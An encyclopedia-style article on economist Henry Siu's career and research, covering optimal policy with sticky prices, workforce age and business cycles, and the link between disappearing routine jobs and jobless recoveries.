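# Henry Siu: career and research of a macroeconomist at the University of British Columbia

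## Training, UBC career and early research on policy and business cycles

Henry E. Siu is a macroeconomist and professor at the Vancouver School of Economics, part of the University of British Columbia (UBC). He studies business cycles, the swings of output and employment around their long-run trend, and how large economic forces affect people's jobs. Economists know him best for a working paper he and Nir Jaimovich released in 2012, which found that middle-wage jobs made up of routine tasks in the United States disappear mostly during recessions and do not come back, so employment lags when output recovers. EconPapers' *Details about Henry E. Siu*, a bibliographic listing, shows 246 citations of that paper, more than for any of his other work.

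Economists who study such jobs sort occupations into four groups. Non-routine cognitive occupations are managerial, professional and technical jobs, mostly among the highest paid. Routine occupations consist of tasks that a worker can do by following well-defined instructions. Routine cognitive occupations are mostly clerical and sales jobs, while routine manual occupations are mostly production, transport, construction and repair jobs. Non-routine manual occupations are service jobs such as cleaning, bartending and personal care, mostly among the lowest paid. Job polarization is the shift of employment away from middle-wage routine jobs toward the highest-paid and lowest-paid non-routine jobs. A jobless recovery is a period after a recession when output grows again but employment keeps falling or barely rises.

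Siu first worked on a different question, how a government should set taxes and inflation. He received his doctorate from Northwestern University in 2002. His adviser was the macroeconomist Lawrence Christiano, according to RePEc Genealogy, a database of economists' advisers and students. By 2004 Siu was publishing from UBC. He was an assistant professor there in 2008, later an associate professor (the rank in his author profile at VoxEU, an economics website), and is now a full professor. His UBC faculty profile, *Henry Siu*, also lists a Faculty Research Fellowship at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private US research organization, and research visits to the central banks of Canada and Australia and the Federal Reserve Banks of Minneapolis, Chicago and St. Louis.

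On March 18, 2008, the Bank of Canada named Siu the first recipient of its Governor's Award. The bank had launched the award in September 2007 for outstanding academics who were fairly early in their careers and worked at Canadian universities in fields related to its mandate: macroeconomics, monetary economics, international finance, and the economics of financial markets and institutions. It gives one award a year, for a non-renewable two-year term. Mark Carney, the bank's governor at the time, said of Siu that "he has already demonstrated significant accomplishments and shows great promise". Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council later gave Siu a research grant of $220,701, which ran from March 2018 to March 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Insight Grants* record. The doctoral theses he has supervised range well beyond his own subjects. The University of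 British Columbia's graduate school lists theses on mortgage lending and local labor markets, firms that unemployed people start, and why companies hoard cash.

### Surprise inflation and the public debt

Siu's most influential work on policy concerns a government whose spending rises and falls unpredictably. Taxing income discourages work, and the damage grows faster than the tax rate, so two years at a middling rate do less harm than one year at a low rate and one at a high rate. The government would therefore like to hold its tax rate steady. If it has borrowed by selling bonds that promise a fixed number of dollars, it can make the bondholders pay for a jump in spending by letting prices rise unexpectedly, which reduces the real value of its debt. The rise has to be a surprise, because lenders who foresaw it would have asked for more interest. In quiet times, a surprise fall in prices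 pays the bondholders back.

In models where every firm can change its price at once, surprise changes in inflation do no harm. V. V. Chari, Christiano and Patrick Kehoe calculated in 1991 that the best policy in such a model, for an economy resembling the postwar United States, would let annual inflation range from about −40 to +40 percent. Economists studying monetary policy alone assumed instead that some firms change prices slowly, and they recommended stable inflation close to zero. Nobody had settled how much inflation should move when surprises both help the government's budget and do harm.

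*Optimal Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Sticky Prices* (Siu, 2001) combined the two considerations in one model. Households work, pay a single tax rate on all their income, and buy some goods with cash and others on credit. Government spending averages a fifth of output and switches at random between a low and a high level. The government commits at the outset to the plan for taxes and money that maximizes households' expected lifetime welfare. Economists call choosing this plan the Ramsey problem. Siu's new assumption was that some firms must set their price for the coming year before they learn what the government will spend.

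The cost of surprise inflation comes from the gap that opens between the two kinds of firm. Output in the model is

$$Y = \left[vY_f^{1/\mu} + (1-v)Y_s^{1/\mu}\right]^{\mu},$$

where $v$ is the share of firms with flexible prices, $Y_f$ and $Y_s$ are what a flexible-price and a sticky-price firm produce, and $\mu$ measures how far firms can mark up their prices over cost. All firms use the same technology, so the economy gets the most out of its labor when $Y_f = Y_s$. A surprise inflation breaks that equality: flexible firms raise their prices, sticky firms cannot, and buyers crowd toward the goods that have become relatively cheap. Siu set the markup at 5 percent, which makes the goods close substitutes. On the model's demand equation, a firm whose price lies 1 percent below the average sells over a fifth more than the average firm. That sensitivity goes a long way to explain why so little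 stickiness changes so much.

Siu solved the model numerically with all prices flexible, and with sticky prices at 5 and 10 percent of firms. All figures below except the autocorrelation are in percent a year.

| | All prices flexible | 5% of firms sticky | 10% of firms sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, average | −1.95 | −2.87 | −2.86 |
| Inflation, standard deviation | 10.06 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
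| Income tax rate, standard deviation | 0.10 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Income tax rate, autocorrelation | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Nominal interest rate, average | 0 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

When 5 percent of firms have sticky prices, the optimal inflation rate varies about one-seventeenth as much as when all prices are flexible, and the tax rate varies about sixteen times as much. Even with only 2 percent of firms having sticky prices, the standard deviation of inflation falls to 1.84 percent. When Siu also assumes that each extra worker adds less to a firm's output, which makes uneven staffing across firms more wasteful, sticky prices at 5 percent of firms reduce the variability of inflation by a factor of 70.

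In one simulation, government spending jumps in year five and stays high for a decade. With flexible prices, inflation rises from −4.7 to 48.6 percent that year, inherited debt loses 36 percent of its real value, and the tax rate barely changes. When 5 percent of firms have sticky prices, inflation rises only from −2.9 to −1.7 percent and inherited debt loses only 2.1 percent of its real value, so the government has to rely more on taxes and borrowing. The tax rate dips at first, then rises by 1.5 percent the following year, and the government keeps borrowing for as long as spending stays high.

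Giving up surprise inflation also changes how debt behaves over the long run. The real value of what a government owes must equal the present value of the surpluses that it will run. If the price level cannot jump, the real debt at the start of a year is nearly the same whether the year brings high spending or low. The surpluses to come must then have nearly the same present value in both cases:

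$$PV(\text{high spending}) \approx PV(\text{low spending}).$$

After a year of high spending, a government has to make up the difference later, and it does the least damage by spreading the extra tax over all future years. Taxes and debt therefore drift much like a random walk instead of returning to their old levels, as Robert Barro had argued in 1979. Siu checked this with spending shocks that had no persistence. The autocorrelation of the tax rate, which is 1 for a series that never returns to its old level, was about zero with flexible prices and 0.99 when 5 percent of firms had sticky prices. In this respect, a government that dislikes volatile inflation is in almost the same position as one that can only issue debt with a fixed real return.

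The Friedman rule, which recommends keeping the nominal interest rate at zero, is also not quite optimal in the model. The best rate is zero when spending is high and slightly positive when it is low.

The best inflation policy depends on the size of the shocks to government spending. In the published version, *Optimal fiscal and monetary policy with sticky prices* (Siu 2004), stable inflation is best when spending fluctuates as it did after the Second World War. When spending alternates between wartime and peacetime levels, the best policy again has extreme swings in inflation, even if many prices are sticky. Bigger swings in spending make a steady tax rate more valuable, and at some point that value outweighs the loss from misdirected labor. Siu had worked on the subject since graduate school. Judging by its title and date, *Essays on dynamic optimal policy with nominal rigidities* (2002)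 is Siu's doctoral dissertation.

Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe reached the peacetime result independently, using a different model of price stickiness. In *Optimal Fiscal and Monetary Policy Under Sticky Prices*, they found that optimal inflation volatility is close to zero even when prices are many times less sticky than empirical estimates suggest. Because the two models differ, the result is unlikely to be an accident of Siu's set-up.

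Siu's result may depend on his assumption that the government borrows for a year at a time. Only an abrupt jump in prices can erode such short-term debt, so inflation might be more useful to a government with other kinds of bonds. Leeper, Leith and Liu (2021) report that several later studies allowed changes in bond prices to help stabilize the debt and still found that the best policy made negligible use of inflation. Teles and Tristani (2024) disagree, at least for large fiscal shocks, where they think the best response of inflation may be substantial. They present this as a departure from the sticky-price literature, including Siu's paper, which they say had established that inflation should never be used this way. This overstates Siu's conclusion, because his paper already made an exception for wartime. The remaining disagreement is about how large a shock has to be before surprise inflation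 does more good than harm.

### Growth, pricing and conscription

Siu's other early papers cover related topics. The oldest is *Growth and Business Cycles*, written with Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the NBER both issued in 2000. The bibliographic listing *Henry E. Siu* on IDEAS shows that it became two 2005 articles titled *Fluctuations in Convex Models of Endogenous Growth*. In an endogenous growth model, people's investment decisions determine the long-run growth rate. Economists usually study growth and business cycles separately, but if investment depends on how uncertain the future looks, short-run fluctuations can alter long-run growth. The first article, which Ennio Stacchetti also co-wrote, examines these effects on growth, and the second examines how well such models explain the business cycle.

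Two further papers return to sticky prices. Siu's 2004 model fixed the share of firms that cannot reprice, but real firms choose when to change a price, and they have more reason to do so when inflation is high. With Michael Devereux, Siu studied this "state-dependent" pricing in *State Dependent Pricing and Business Cycle Asymmetries* (2007), on why upswings and downswings are not mirror images. *Time consistent monetary policy with endogenous price rigidity* (2008) includes the firms' choice in a policy problem and also drops the assumption that the government can bind itself to a plan forever. A plan is time-consistent if the government will still want to carry it out when the time comes. Surprise inflation is the standard example of the difficulty, because a government that has promised stable prices is always somewhat tempted to inflate once lenders have lent.

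*The fiscal role of conscription in the U.S. World War II effort* (2008) is related to the wartime case in the 2004 paper. A draft lets a government pay soldiers less than volunteers would demand. It acts as a tax in kind on the people who serve and helps absorb a fiscal shock by reducing the amount the government must raise through income taxes, borrowing or inflation. EconPapers lists 11 citations for the conscription article and 8 for the paper on time consistency, compared with 173 for the 2004 paper on sticky prices.

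### Nir Jaimovich and the age of the workforce

By 2006 Siu was working with Nir Jaimovich, a macroeconomist who has been his main co-author ever since. They presented their first joint paper at that year's Society for Economic Dynamics meeting. The Minneapolis Fed published the paper, *The Young, the Old, and the Restless* (Siu and Jaimovich, 2007), as a staff report in March 2007. The report listed Jaimovich as a consultant to the bank, and by 2014 he was at Duke University. With this partnership, Siu turned from studying how governments should respond to economic shocks to studying which workers bear them.

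The paper starts from the fact that young people's working hours vary much more over the business cycle than those of people in their prime working years. An economy with many young workers should therefore have larger booms and slumps than an otherwise identical economy with few, even if people of the same age behave identically in both. The postwar history of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) makes it possible to test this, because they all went through dramatic demographic change but the timing and details differed from country to country.

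*The Young, the Old, and the Restless* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2009) used those differences in a panel-data analysis, which followed the seven countries over time and compared the age mix of each workforce with the volatility of its business cycle. In a single country, many young people might have entered the workforce in the same decade as oil shocks or bad policy, making the effects hard to separate. Comparing seven countries whose age mix changed at different times makes this easier. Jaimovich and Siu found that the age mix has a large and statistically significant effect on cyclical volatility and accounts for a significant fraction of its variation across the G7.

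They related the result to the decline in US business cycle volatility that began in the mid-1980s, which economists call the Great Moderation. If Jaimovich and Siu are right, the aging of the baby boomers explains part of this decline, which is often attributed to better central banking. The evidence is limited because a country's age mix changes slowly, so seven countries provide only a handful of distinct demographic swings. But the direction of causation is unusually clear for macroeconomics, because the size of today's young workforce depends largely on births about two decades ago, which today's recession cannot have caused. The article is Siu's most cited work outside his research on routine jobs.

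It left open why young people's hours vary so much. The cause could be labor supply, since young people may be more willing to stop working when pay is poor, perhaps to study or live with their parents. It could also be labor demand, since employers' need for young workers may rise and fall more sharply over the cycle. Jaimovich, Pruitt and Siu (2013), in *The Demand for Youth*, separated the two explanations by looking at wages alongside hours.

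In the data, young workers have more volatile hours and more volatile wages than prime-aged workers. Jaimovich and colleagues argued that a general class of models in which the age groups differ only in labor supply cannot produce both facts together, and they showed that a simple model with differences in labor demand can. If employers' demand for both groups moved in the same way and the young merely reacted more strongly to a change in pay, their hours would swing more but their wages would swing less, because a small change in the wage would be enough to bring them into work or send them home. The argument uses wage data, so it needs no direct measure of employers' demand. It does not rule out that labor supply also differs by age.

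In *What should I be when I grow up?* (2016), a later paper with Jaimovich, Martin Gervais and Yaniv Yedid-Levi, Siu studied the related question of why young people are unemployed more often than older people. An earlier version attributed the difference to young people still searching for the right career, according to Equitable Growth's *Youth unemployment, finding a career, and labor market churn*.

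## Job polarization and jobless recoveries: the work with Nir Jaimovich from 2012

In *The Trend is the Cycle* (2012), Jaimovich and Siu turned from the age of the workforce to its occupations. They argued that the decline of middle-wage routine jobs in the United States was connected to the slow recovery of employment after recent recessions. Economists already knew about both, but most treated the first as a gradual trend and the second as a separate puzzle about business cycles.

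The paper took eight years to reach a journal, and Jaimovich and Siu made its claims more cautious along the way. The first version is dated February 2012, and the NBER issued it as a working paper that August. In the August version, they wrote that "job polarization is not a gradual process". In the March 2014 revision, they wrote only that polarization "has an important cyclical component". They also changed the paper's best-known number, the share of routine job losses that occurred in or near recessions, from 92 percent in 2012 to 88 percent from 2014 on. In November 2018 they renamed the paper *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published it in its first issue of 2020 (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020).

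### Routine jobs disappear in steps

Routine occupations accounted for about 56 percent of US employment in 1982 and 42 percent in 2017, according to the 2018 revision by Jaimovich and Siu. The routine share had been falling since at least 1967 simply because other kinds of work were growing, so they looked mainly at per capita employment, the number of people in routine jobs divided by the population aged 16 and over. This measure stayed roughly constant until the late 1980s, then fell by 29 log points between 1990 and 2017.

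A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of a number. Small changes are almost the same in log points as in percent, but large ones differ. A fall of 29 log points is a fall of about 25 percent, since $e^{-0.29} \approx 0.75$. By the end of the period there were about eight fewer routine workers for every 100 people aged 16 and over.

Per capita routine employment fell in three steps. It fell 3.5 percent between its 1990 peak and the end of the 1991 recession, and another 1.8 percent in the recovery, then rebounded slightly and stayed flat for years. It fell 6.2 percent in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession, leveled off again, and fell 11.3 percent in the two years around the end of the 2009 recession. It had not recovered by December 2017.

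The 88 percent figure is the share of the 29-point fall that happened during a recession or within six months before or after one. On the NBER's dates, those periods add up to about 70 months, roughly a fifth of the time between 1990 and 2017. The net loss over the other twenty-odd years was only about 3.5 log points.

### Slow recoveries in employment

Jaimovich and Siu compared three early recessions with three recent ones to connect these losses with jobless recoveries. They named each recession after the year of its trough and left out the 1980 recession because another followed too soon. They smoothed the monthly survey data to remove fluctuations lasting less than 18 months. The last row of the table comes from a calculation explained below.

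| Year of trough | 1970 | 1975 | 1982 | 1991 | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months after trough until employment stopped falling | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| Months until employment was back at its trough level | 16 | 10 | 4 | 31 | 55 | 76 |
| Months until output regained half its loss | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Routine jobs as % of all jobs lost | 97 | 97 | 145 | 89 | 91 | 94 |
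| Months until employment would have stopped falling if routine jobs had recovered as before | – | – | – | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Output recovered about as quickly after the recent recessions as after the early ones, but employment took an average of 21 months to turn around in the recent recoveries, compared with four in the early ones.

Routine jobs made up 58 percent of employment on average in the early period and 51 percent in the later one, but they accounted for nearly all the jobs lost in every recession. (Their share of the losses in 1982 exceeds 100 percent because non-routine employment grew during that recession.) Recessions before 1990 also destroyed mostly routine jobs, but routine employment began to recover within seven months of each trough. After 1990, the lost routine jobs stopped coming back.

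Non-routine employment behaved differently in 1991, when it dipped by only 0.4 percent and started growing again as soon as the recession ended. The contrast is weaker for 2009, when non-routine employment fell 1.1 percent in the ten months before the trough and another 1.8 percent in the sixteen months after it. Jaimovich and Siu acknowledge that routine jobs alone do not explain the weak labor market of those years.

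### What if routine jobs had recovered?

Routine jobs were only about half of all employment, so their failure to recover might not have been enough to delay the recovery of total employment. To check, Jaimovich and Siu calculated how total employment would have changed if routine jobs had recovered as they used to.

They first took the path of routine employment over the 24 months after each of the three early troughs and averaged the three. On this average path, routine employment falls for five months and is back above its trough level after about eleven. They then scaled the path to fit each recent recession, so that the fall in the first five months matched the fall that actually occurred. Finally they added the actual number of non-routine jobs:

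$$\hat{E}_t = R_0\,e^{s\,\bar{r}_t} + N_t.$$

Here $\hat{E}_t$ is hypothetical total employment $t$ months after the trough, $R_0$ is routine employment at the trough, $\bar{r}_t$ is the average log change in routine employment over the first $t$ months of the early recoveries, $s$ is the scaling factor and $N_t$ is actual non-routine employment. For 2009, $s$ is greater than one, which would have exaggerated the later rebound as well as the initial fall, so Jaimovich and Siu used the unscaled average from the twelfth month onward.

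In this calculation, employment stops falling 5, 5 and 7 months after the troughs of 1991, 2001 and 2009. It returns to its trough level within 10, 10 and 18 months, compared with the actual 31, 55 and 76. If non-routine jobs follow their old pattern instead and routine jobs are left as they were, there is no clear recovery after any of the three recessions.

This accounting calculation shows which jobs were missing from the recoveries but not why. The result would be the same if imports or weak demand, rather than technology, had eliminated them. The calculation also takes non-routine employment as given. Some people who took non-routine work after a recession might have returned to routine jobs if employers had offered them. In that case, the calculation counts those people twice and makes the hypothetical recovery look too strong.

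### A model that did not survive

The earlier versions did offer a causal mechanism. In the model of the 2014 revision, technology steadily makes highly skilled work more productive while routine work stays the same. An unemployed routine worker can look for another routine job or for a job that teaches the skills for better-paid work. The worker compares

$$p(\theta_M)\,(W_M - U_M) \quad\text{with}\quad \varepsilon\,p(\theta_S)\,(W_S - U_M),$$

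where $M$ stands for the routine market and $S$ for the market in which workers switch occupation. The chance of finding a job, $p$, rises with $\theta$, the number of vacancies per job seeker. $W$ is the value of having the job and $U_M$ the value of being unemployed. The factor $\varepsilon$ is at most one, because people tend to search less effectively outside their own occupation, where they have fewer contacts.

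As skilled work becomes more productive, the right-hand side eventually exceeds the left, and from then on routine workers who lose their jobs try to switch to skilled work. In normal times few of them lose their jobs, so routine employment declines slowly. A recession lowers the productivity of every job, and routine jobs, which had the smallest surplus, are no longer worth keeping and end all at once. When productivity recovers, output rebounds immediately. Employment lags because the displaced workers are searching in the market where jobs are harder to find.

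Jaimovich and Siu proved that the model has no jobless recoveries if switching is as easy as any other search ($\varepsilon = 1$). They noted that other differences between the markets, such as higher recruiting costs, could also produce jobless recoveries. When they removed the technological trend, employment recovered along with output.

The model showed that a smooth trend in technology could produce sudden job losses and slow recoveries, but it did not estimate how much technology had actually contributed. By the 2018 revision, Jaimovich and Siu had replaced the model with evidence from US states and other countries. The final paper relies on other economists' work, beginning with a 2003 study by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, for the claim that technology is the main reason routine jobs disappear.

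### Manufacturing, construction and education

The decline of manufacturing does not fully explain the pattern, although routine jobs are common in factories and factory employment also stopped recovering after recessions. Jaimovich and Siu found that manufacturing accounted for only 37 percent of the routine jobs lost since 1990. In the rest of the economy, per capita routine employment still fell by 22 log points.

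They also repeated the counterfactual for manufacturing, letting factory jobs recover as they had after the early recessions. Total employment would then have regained its trough level 23 months after the 1991 recession instead of 31. After the 2001 and 2009 recessions, it would still have been below that level two years later. Manufacturing was too small to make more difference because it provided about 18 percent of employment in the mid-1980s and less than 10 percent by 2017. Construction accounted for only 6 percent of the lost routine jobs, and changing its recoveries had almost no effect on total employment.

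Education does not explain the jobless recoveries, although less educated workers lose more jobs in recessions and their share of the workforce has been shrinking. If education were the cause, high school graduates should have fared about equally badly in every kind of job, but they fared much worse in routine jobs. In the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009, their per capita employment in routine jobs fell by 3.6, 4.0 and 13.2 percent, compared with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 percent in non-routine jobs. Among people with some college education but no degree, per capita employment after 1990 rose 24 percent in non-routine jobs and fell 7 percent in routine ones.

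These comparisons make it hard to explain the pattern by industry or schooling. They do not distinguish technology from other causes that affect routine work across many industries, such as moving clerical jobs abroad.

### Evidence from the states

The national figures cover only three jobless recoveries, so Jaimovich and Siu looked for more evidence in individual states. They compared the 34 states that had a recession around 1982 with the 35 that had one around 2009. In the median state, routine jobs accounted for 110 percent of the job losses in the earlier recessions and 93 percent in the later ones.

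In the two years after the 1982 recession, the median state gained 156 percent of the jobs it had lost, relative to population. In the two years after the 2009 recession, the median state lost more jobs, equal to a quarter of its original losses, and no state returned to its previous peak. If routine jobs had recovered in each state as they did after 1982, the median state would have regained 128 percent of its losses.

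This shows that a few large states were not driving the national result. But it repeats the same accounting on a smaller scale, and it compares two national recessions that differed in many other ways. Burger and Schwartz (2018), whom Jaimovich and Siu cite in support, come closer to testing the mechanism. They cover more state recessions, including some that did not coincide with national ones, and find that a jobless recovery was more likely where the routine share of employment had been falling faster when the recession began.

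### Two checks on the US pattern

The result could still depend on which jobs economists choose to call routine. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, avoided this choice by using a statistical model to sort 21 groups of occupations into two clusters. The model used quarterly US data from 1976 to 2013 on how employment in each group grew and shrank, with no information about the tasks people performed.

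The clusters were close to the usual division. One contained machine operators, construction workers, mechanics, drivers and sales staff, and the other contained managers and professionals. Only some service occupations, such as cleaning and food service, were hard to place. The estimates also showed a break around 1990. In the routine cluster, underlying growth during expansions fell from 0.16 percent to −0.03 percent a quarter, and the decline during recessions steepened from 0.70 percent to 1.24 percent a quarter. Without the break, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after all three recent recessions.

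This is good evidence that the change was real and that many routine occupations shared it. But growth in the non-routine cluster during expansions also halved, from 1.06 to 0.54 percent a quarter, so slower growth in non-routine work may be part of the reason recoveries became weaker.

In *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan found that recessions hit workers of all skill levels at about the same time, and that even the highly skilled suffered, particularly in the last two downturns they studied. They found no evidence that polarization caused the drop in job-finding at the time. That is hard to reconcile with Jaimovich and Siu's early model, in which displaced routine workers are slow to find jobs because they are changing occupation. It is easier to reconcile with the accounting result, which concerns the number of jobs in each occupation and not how quickly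 unemployed people find work.

### Other countries

Routine jobs have also been disappearing in other rich countries, which use much the same technology. If technology causes jobless recoveries, these countries should have them too. Graetz and Michaels (2016) tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, a draft of an article published the following year, using 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They compared recoveries before and after 1985, and used data on 28 industries to see whether the most routine-intensive ones recovered more slowly.

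Across the 17 countries, hours worked grew 0.29 log points less in the first year of recoveries after 1985 than in earlier ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.57). GDP growth fell by more, 1.09 points, so recoveries had become weaker but not more jobless.

The comparison between industries gave a similar result. Graetz and Michaels estimated how much hours growth in the first year of recovery had worsened after 1985 for an industry one standard deviation more routine-intensive than average. The extra slowdown was 0.27 log points across all the countries (standard error 0.30) and 2.01 in the United States alone (standard error 0.77). Their results support Jaimovich and Siu's theory for the United States but contradict a general version of it. However, using an alternative measure, they found some sign of slower job growth in the first year of recent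 recoveries in industries that relied heavily on information technology.

Graetz and Michaels suggested that the explanation may be particular to the United States. American firms may adopt technology differently, longer unemployment benefits may have slowed hiring, or weaker unions may have made it easier for employers to replace workers during recessions.

Jaimovich and Siu replied in the 2018 revision that Graetz and Michaels had data on industries, not occupations. They also presented their own figures for 14 Western European countries from 1971 to 2012. They divided the change in employment in the first year of recovery by the employment lost in the recession, to make mild and severe recessions comparable. Before 1990 the average was 1.44, meaning employment more than regained its losses. After 1990 it was −0.73, meaning employment kept falling. The same measure for output barely changed.

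Neither side had the data to settle the matter. Jaimovich and Siu's European figures show that recoveries became more jobless after 1990, but they do not show which jobs were missing because they do not separate routine jobs from others. Their objection to industry data has some merit, because most of the shift away from routine work happens within industries. But the pattern did appear in the same kind of data for the United States, so crude measurement is unlikely to be the whole reason it did not appear elsewhere. Jaimovich and Siu concluded that the international link "deserves further study".

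### The 2020 recession and after

The pandemic recession was the first test of the thesis on data that Jaimovich and Siu had not already used. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the job losses of March and April 2020 were unprecedented since the Second World War. If a permanent loss of routine jobs had again held back total employment, employment should have kept falling long after the recession ended in April.

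Employment instead began to recover almost at once, and nearly half of the lost jobs were back by June. In *This chart shows how employment in the US today compares to pre-pandemic times*, Richter (2023) reported that the economy as a whole had regained the nearly 20 million jobs it lost, while leisure and hospitality and the public sector lagged behind. Leisure and hospitality employs many cooks, waiters, bartenders and cleaners, whose jobs are non-routine manual. The recovery was therefore slow partly in a kind of work that had held up well in earlier recessions. These figures are for industries, so they do not measure how many routine jobs returned.

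The 2020 recovery shows that a recession need not be followed by a jobless recovery, even after decades of decline in routine work. But it is weaker evidence against the explanation for the jobless recoveries of 1991, 2001 and 2009, because many employers laid people off temporarily in 2020 and called them back when they reopened. In the early model, employment lags because displaced workers have to find a new occupation, which workers who return to their old jobs don't have to do.

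Job polarization may also have ended. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, found that employment had fallen in low-paid and middle-paid US occupations and grown in highly paid ones. Retail sales jobs, which count as routine cognitive, fell by 25 percent in a decade, probably because of online shopping. The ten-year figure doesn't show whether those jobs were lost during the recession or steadily over the years. In Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025), Deming said the mix of occupations had changed faster since 2019, after a quiet period that began around 1990.

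Routine work can therefore keep shrinking after polarization stops. But the low-paid service jobs that grew while routine jobs disappeared are no longer growing, so displaced routine workers have fewer alternatives than they had in the period Jaimovich and Siu studied.

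## Who lost routine jobs, and what policy could do: research from 2014

Jaimovich and Siu's work on recessions showed when routine jobs disappeared, but not who would once have held them or what those people did instead. They took up these questions with Guido Matias Cortes, a labor economist then at the University of Manchester and now at York University in Canada. Cortes had already used data that follow the same people over many years to study where workers go when they leave routine jobs. By October 2013 the three had written a draft with Christopher Nekarda of the US Federal Reserve Board.

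### Fewer people entering routine work

Routine employment can shrink because more people leave it or because fewer people enter it. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) measured both flows with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey. The CPS interviews each household for several months in a row, so they could match about 70 percent of households from one month to the next. *Labour Economics* published the study in 2020 under a new title.

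They sorted people aged 16 to 75 into ten states: employed in one of the four occupation groups, unemployed after a job in one of the four, unemployed with no recorded occupation, or out of the labor force. For each month from 1976 to 2012, they calculated how many people moved between states. The share of the population in state $j$ next month is then

$$S_{j,t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \rho_{ij,t}\,S_{i,t},$$

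where $S_{i,t}$ is the share in state $i$ this month and $\rho_{ij,t}$ is the fraction of them who move from $i$ to $j$.

To see which moves mattered, Cortes and colleagues ran this equation forward with some of the rates frozen at their pre-decline levels, those of the late 1970s for routine manual jobs and the 1980s for routine cognitive ones. They let the other rates change as they actually did. Actual routine employment fell from a peak of 36.1 percent of the population to 32.0 percent in early 2007 and 27.0 percent at the end of 2012. The table shows how much of that fall the frozen rates would have prevented.

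| Rates frozen at their old level | Fall prevented by early 2007 | Fall prevented by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine work | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labor force into routine work | 5% | 29% |
| From routine work out of the labor force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

Most of the fall in routine employment that these rates can explain came from fewer people entering routine jobs, especially after the 2009 recession. Changes in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed had almost no effect. This fits Jaimovich and Siu's earlier finding that recessions had always destroyed routine jobs, but that those jobs had stopped coming back afterward.

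Unemployed routine workers became much less likely to return to their old kind of work. In the late 1970s, 23.1 percent of unemployed routine manual workers found another routine manual job in an average month. Between mid-2009 and 2012, only 13.9 percent did. The rate for routine cognitive workers fell from 15.8 percent in the 1980s to 7.9 percent, while the rates for the two non-routine groups fell by only about three points. Before the 2009 recession, more switching between occupations had largely made up for the lower chance of returning. Routine manual workers switched mainly to routine cognitive and non-routine manual jobs, while routine cognitive workers more often moved up to non-routine cognitive ones. After 2009, unemployed routine workers instead stayed out of work longer.

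Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because Americans were getting older and better educated. Cortes and colleagues divided the population into 144 groups by sex, age, education, race and marital status. When they held the size of each group constant, they found that demographic change explained roughly 30 percent of the fall in routine manual employment and less than 10 percent of the fall in routine cognitive employment.

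They also let the groups change size and held constant only the rates at which people within each group moved. This made exits more important in the early years. Up to 2007, exits from the labor force accounted for 27 percent of the decline, entries from outside the labor force for 18 percent, and entries from unemployment for none. By the end of 2012, exits accounted for only 7 percent, entries from outside the labor force for 29 percent, and entries from unemployment for 16 percent. Much of the combined effect came from people aged 16 to 34, so the decline was largely a matter of young people not getting into routine work.

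The data end when the labor market was still weak and every group of unemployed workers was finding jobs more slowly than before, so part of the drop in entry after 2009 may have been temporary. But a weak economy alone does not explain why the drop was about three times as large for routine workers.

### The groups behind the decline

Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *Disappearing routine jobs*, compared the population at two dates instead of following monthly moves. The share of people aged 20 to 64 who worked in routine jobs fell from 40.5 percent in 1979 to 31.2 percent in 2014. They split this change into a composition effect, from groups growing or shrinking, and a propensity effect, from people within a group becoming more or less likely to do routine work. An interaction term captures the overlap:

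$$\Delta \pi = \sum_g \Delta w_g\,\pi_{g0} + \sum_g w_{g0}\,\Delta\pi_g + \sum_g \Delta w_g\,\Delta\pi_g.$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $\pi_g$ is the fraction of the group in a given kind of job, the subscript 0 marks the starting year, and $\Delta$ is the change between the two years.

Men aged 20 to 29 with a high school diploma and no further education are the clearest example. They shrank from 6.27 to 3.82 percent of the population, and the fraction of them in routine manual jobs fell from 61.36 to 34.99 percent. In percentage points of the whole population, the three effects are:

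- composition: $(3.82 - 6.27) \times 0.6136 = -1.50$
- propensity: $6.27 \times (0.3499 - 0.6136) = -1.65$
- interaction: $(3.82 - 6.27) \times (0.3499 - 0.6136) = +0.65$

The interaction is positive because the lower propensity applied to a group that had shrunk. Together the effects total −2.5 points, or 31 percent of the 8.1-point fall in routine manual employment, although the group made up only about 6 percent of the population at the start.

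The composition effect for a single group can be misleading. Many young men who would once have stopped at high school now go to college, and some of them still take routine manual jobs, which the formula counts under another group. Only the sum over all groups measures the effect of demographic change. Using that sum, Cortes and colleagues found that changes in propensity drove most of the decline, and that a small set of groups accounted for those changes.

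According to the summary of the 2017 results in *The Macroeconomics of Automation* (Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, 2020), the other men who contributed to the decline in routine jobs were high school dropouts of all ages and older high school graduates. More men in these groups ended up in low-paid non-routine manual jobs or without work. Women contributed mainly to the decline in routine cognitive jobs, most of which they hold. In the worker-flows study, holding only women's rates of movement constant reproduced much of the effect on those jobs.

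The 2017 comparison does not follow individuals. A 25-year-old in 2014 had not been born in 1979, so "ended up" means that such people now do something different from their predecessors, not necessarily that they lost a routine job.

### Why a standard model explained so little

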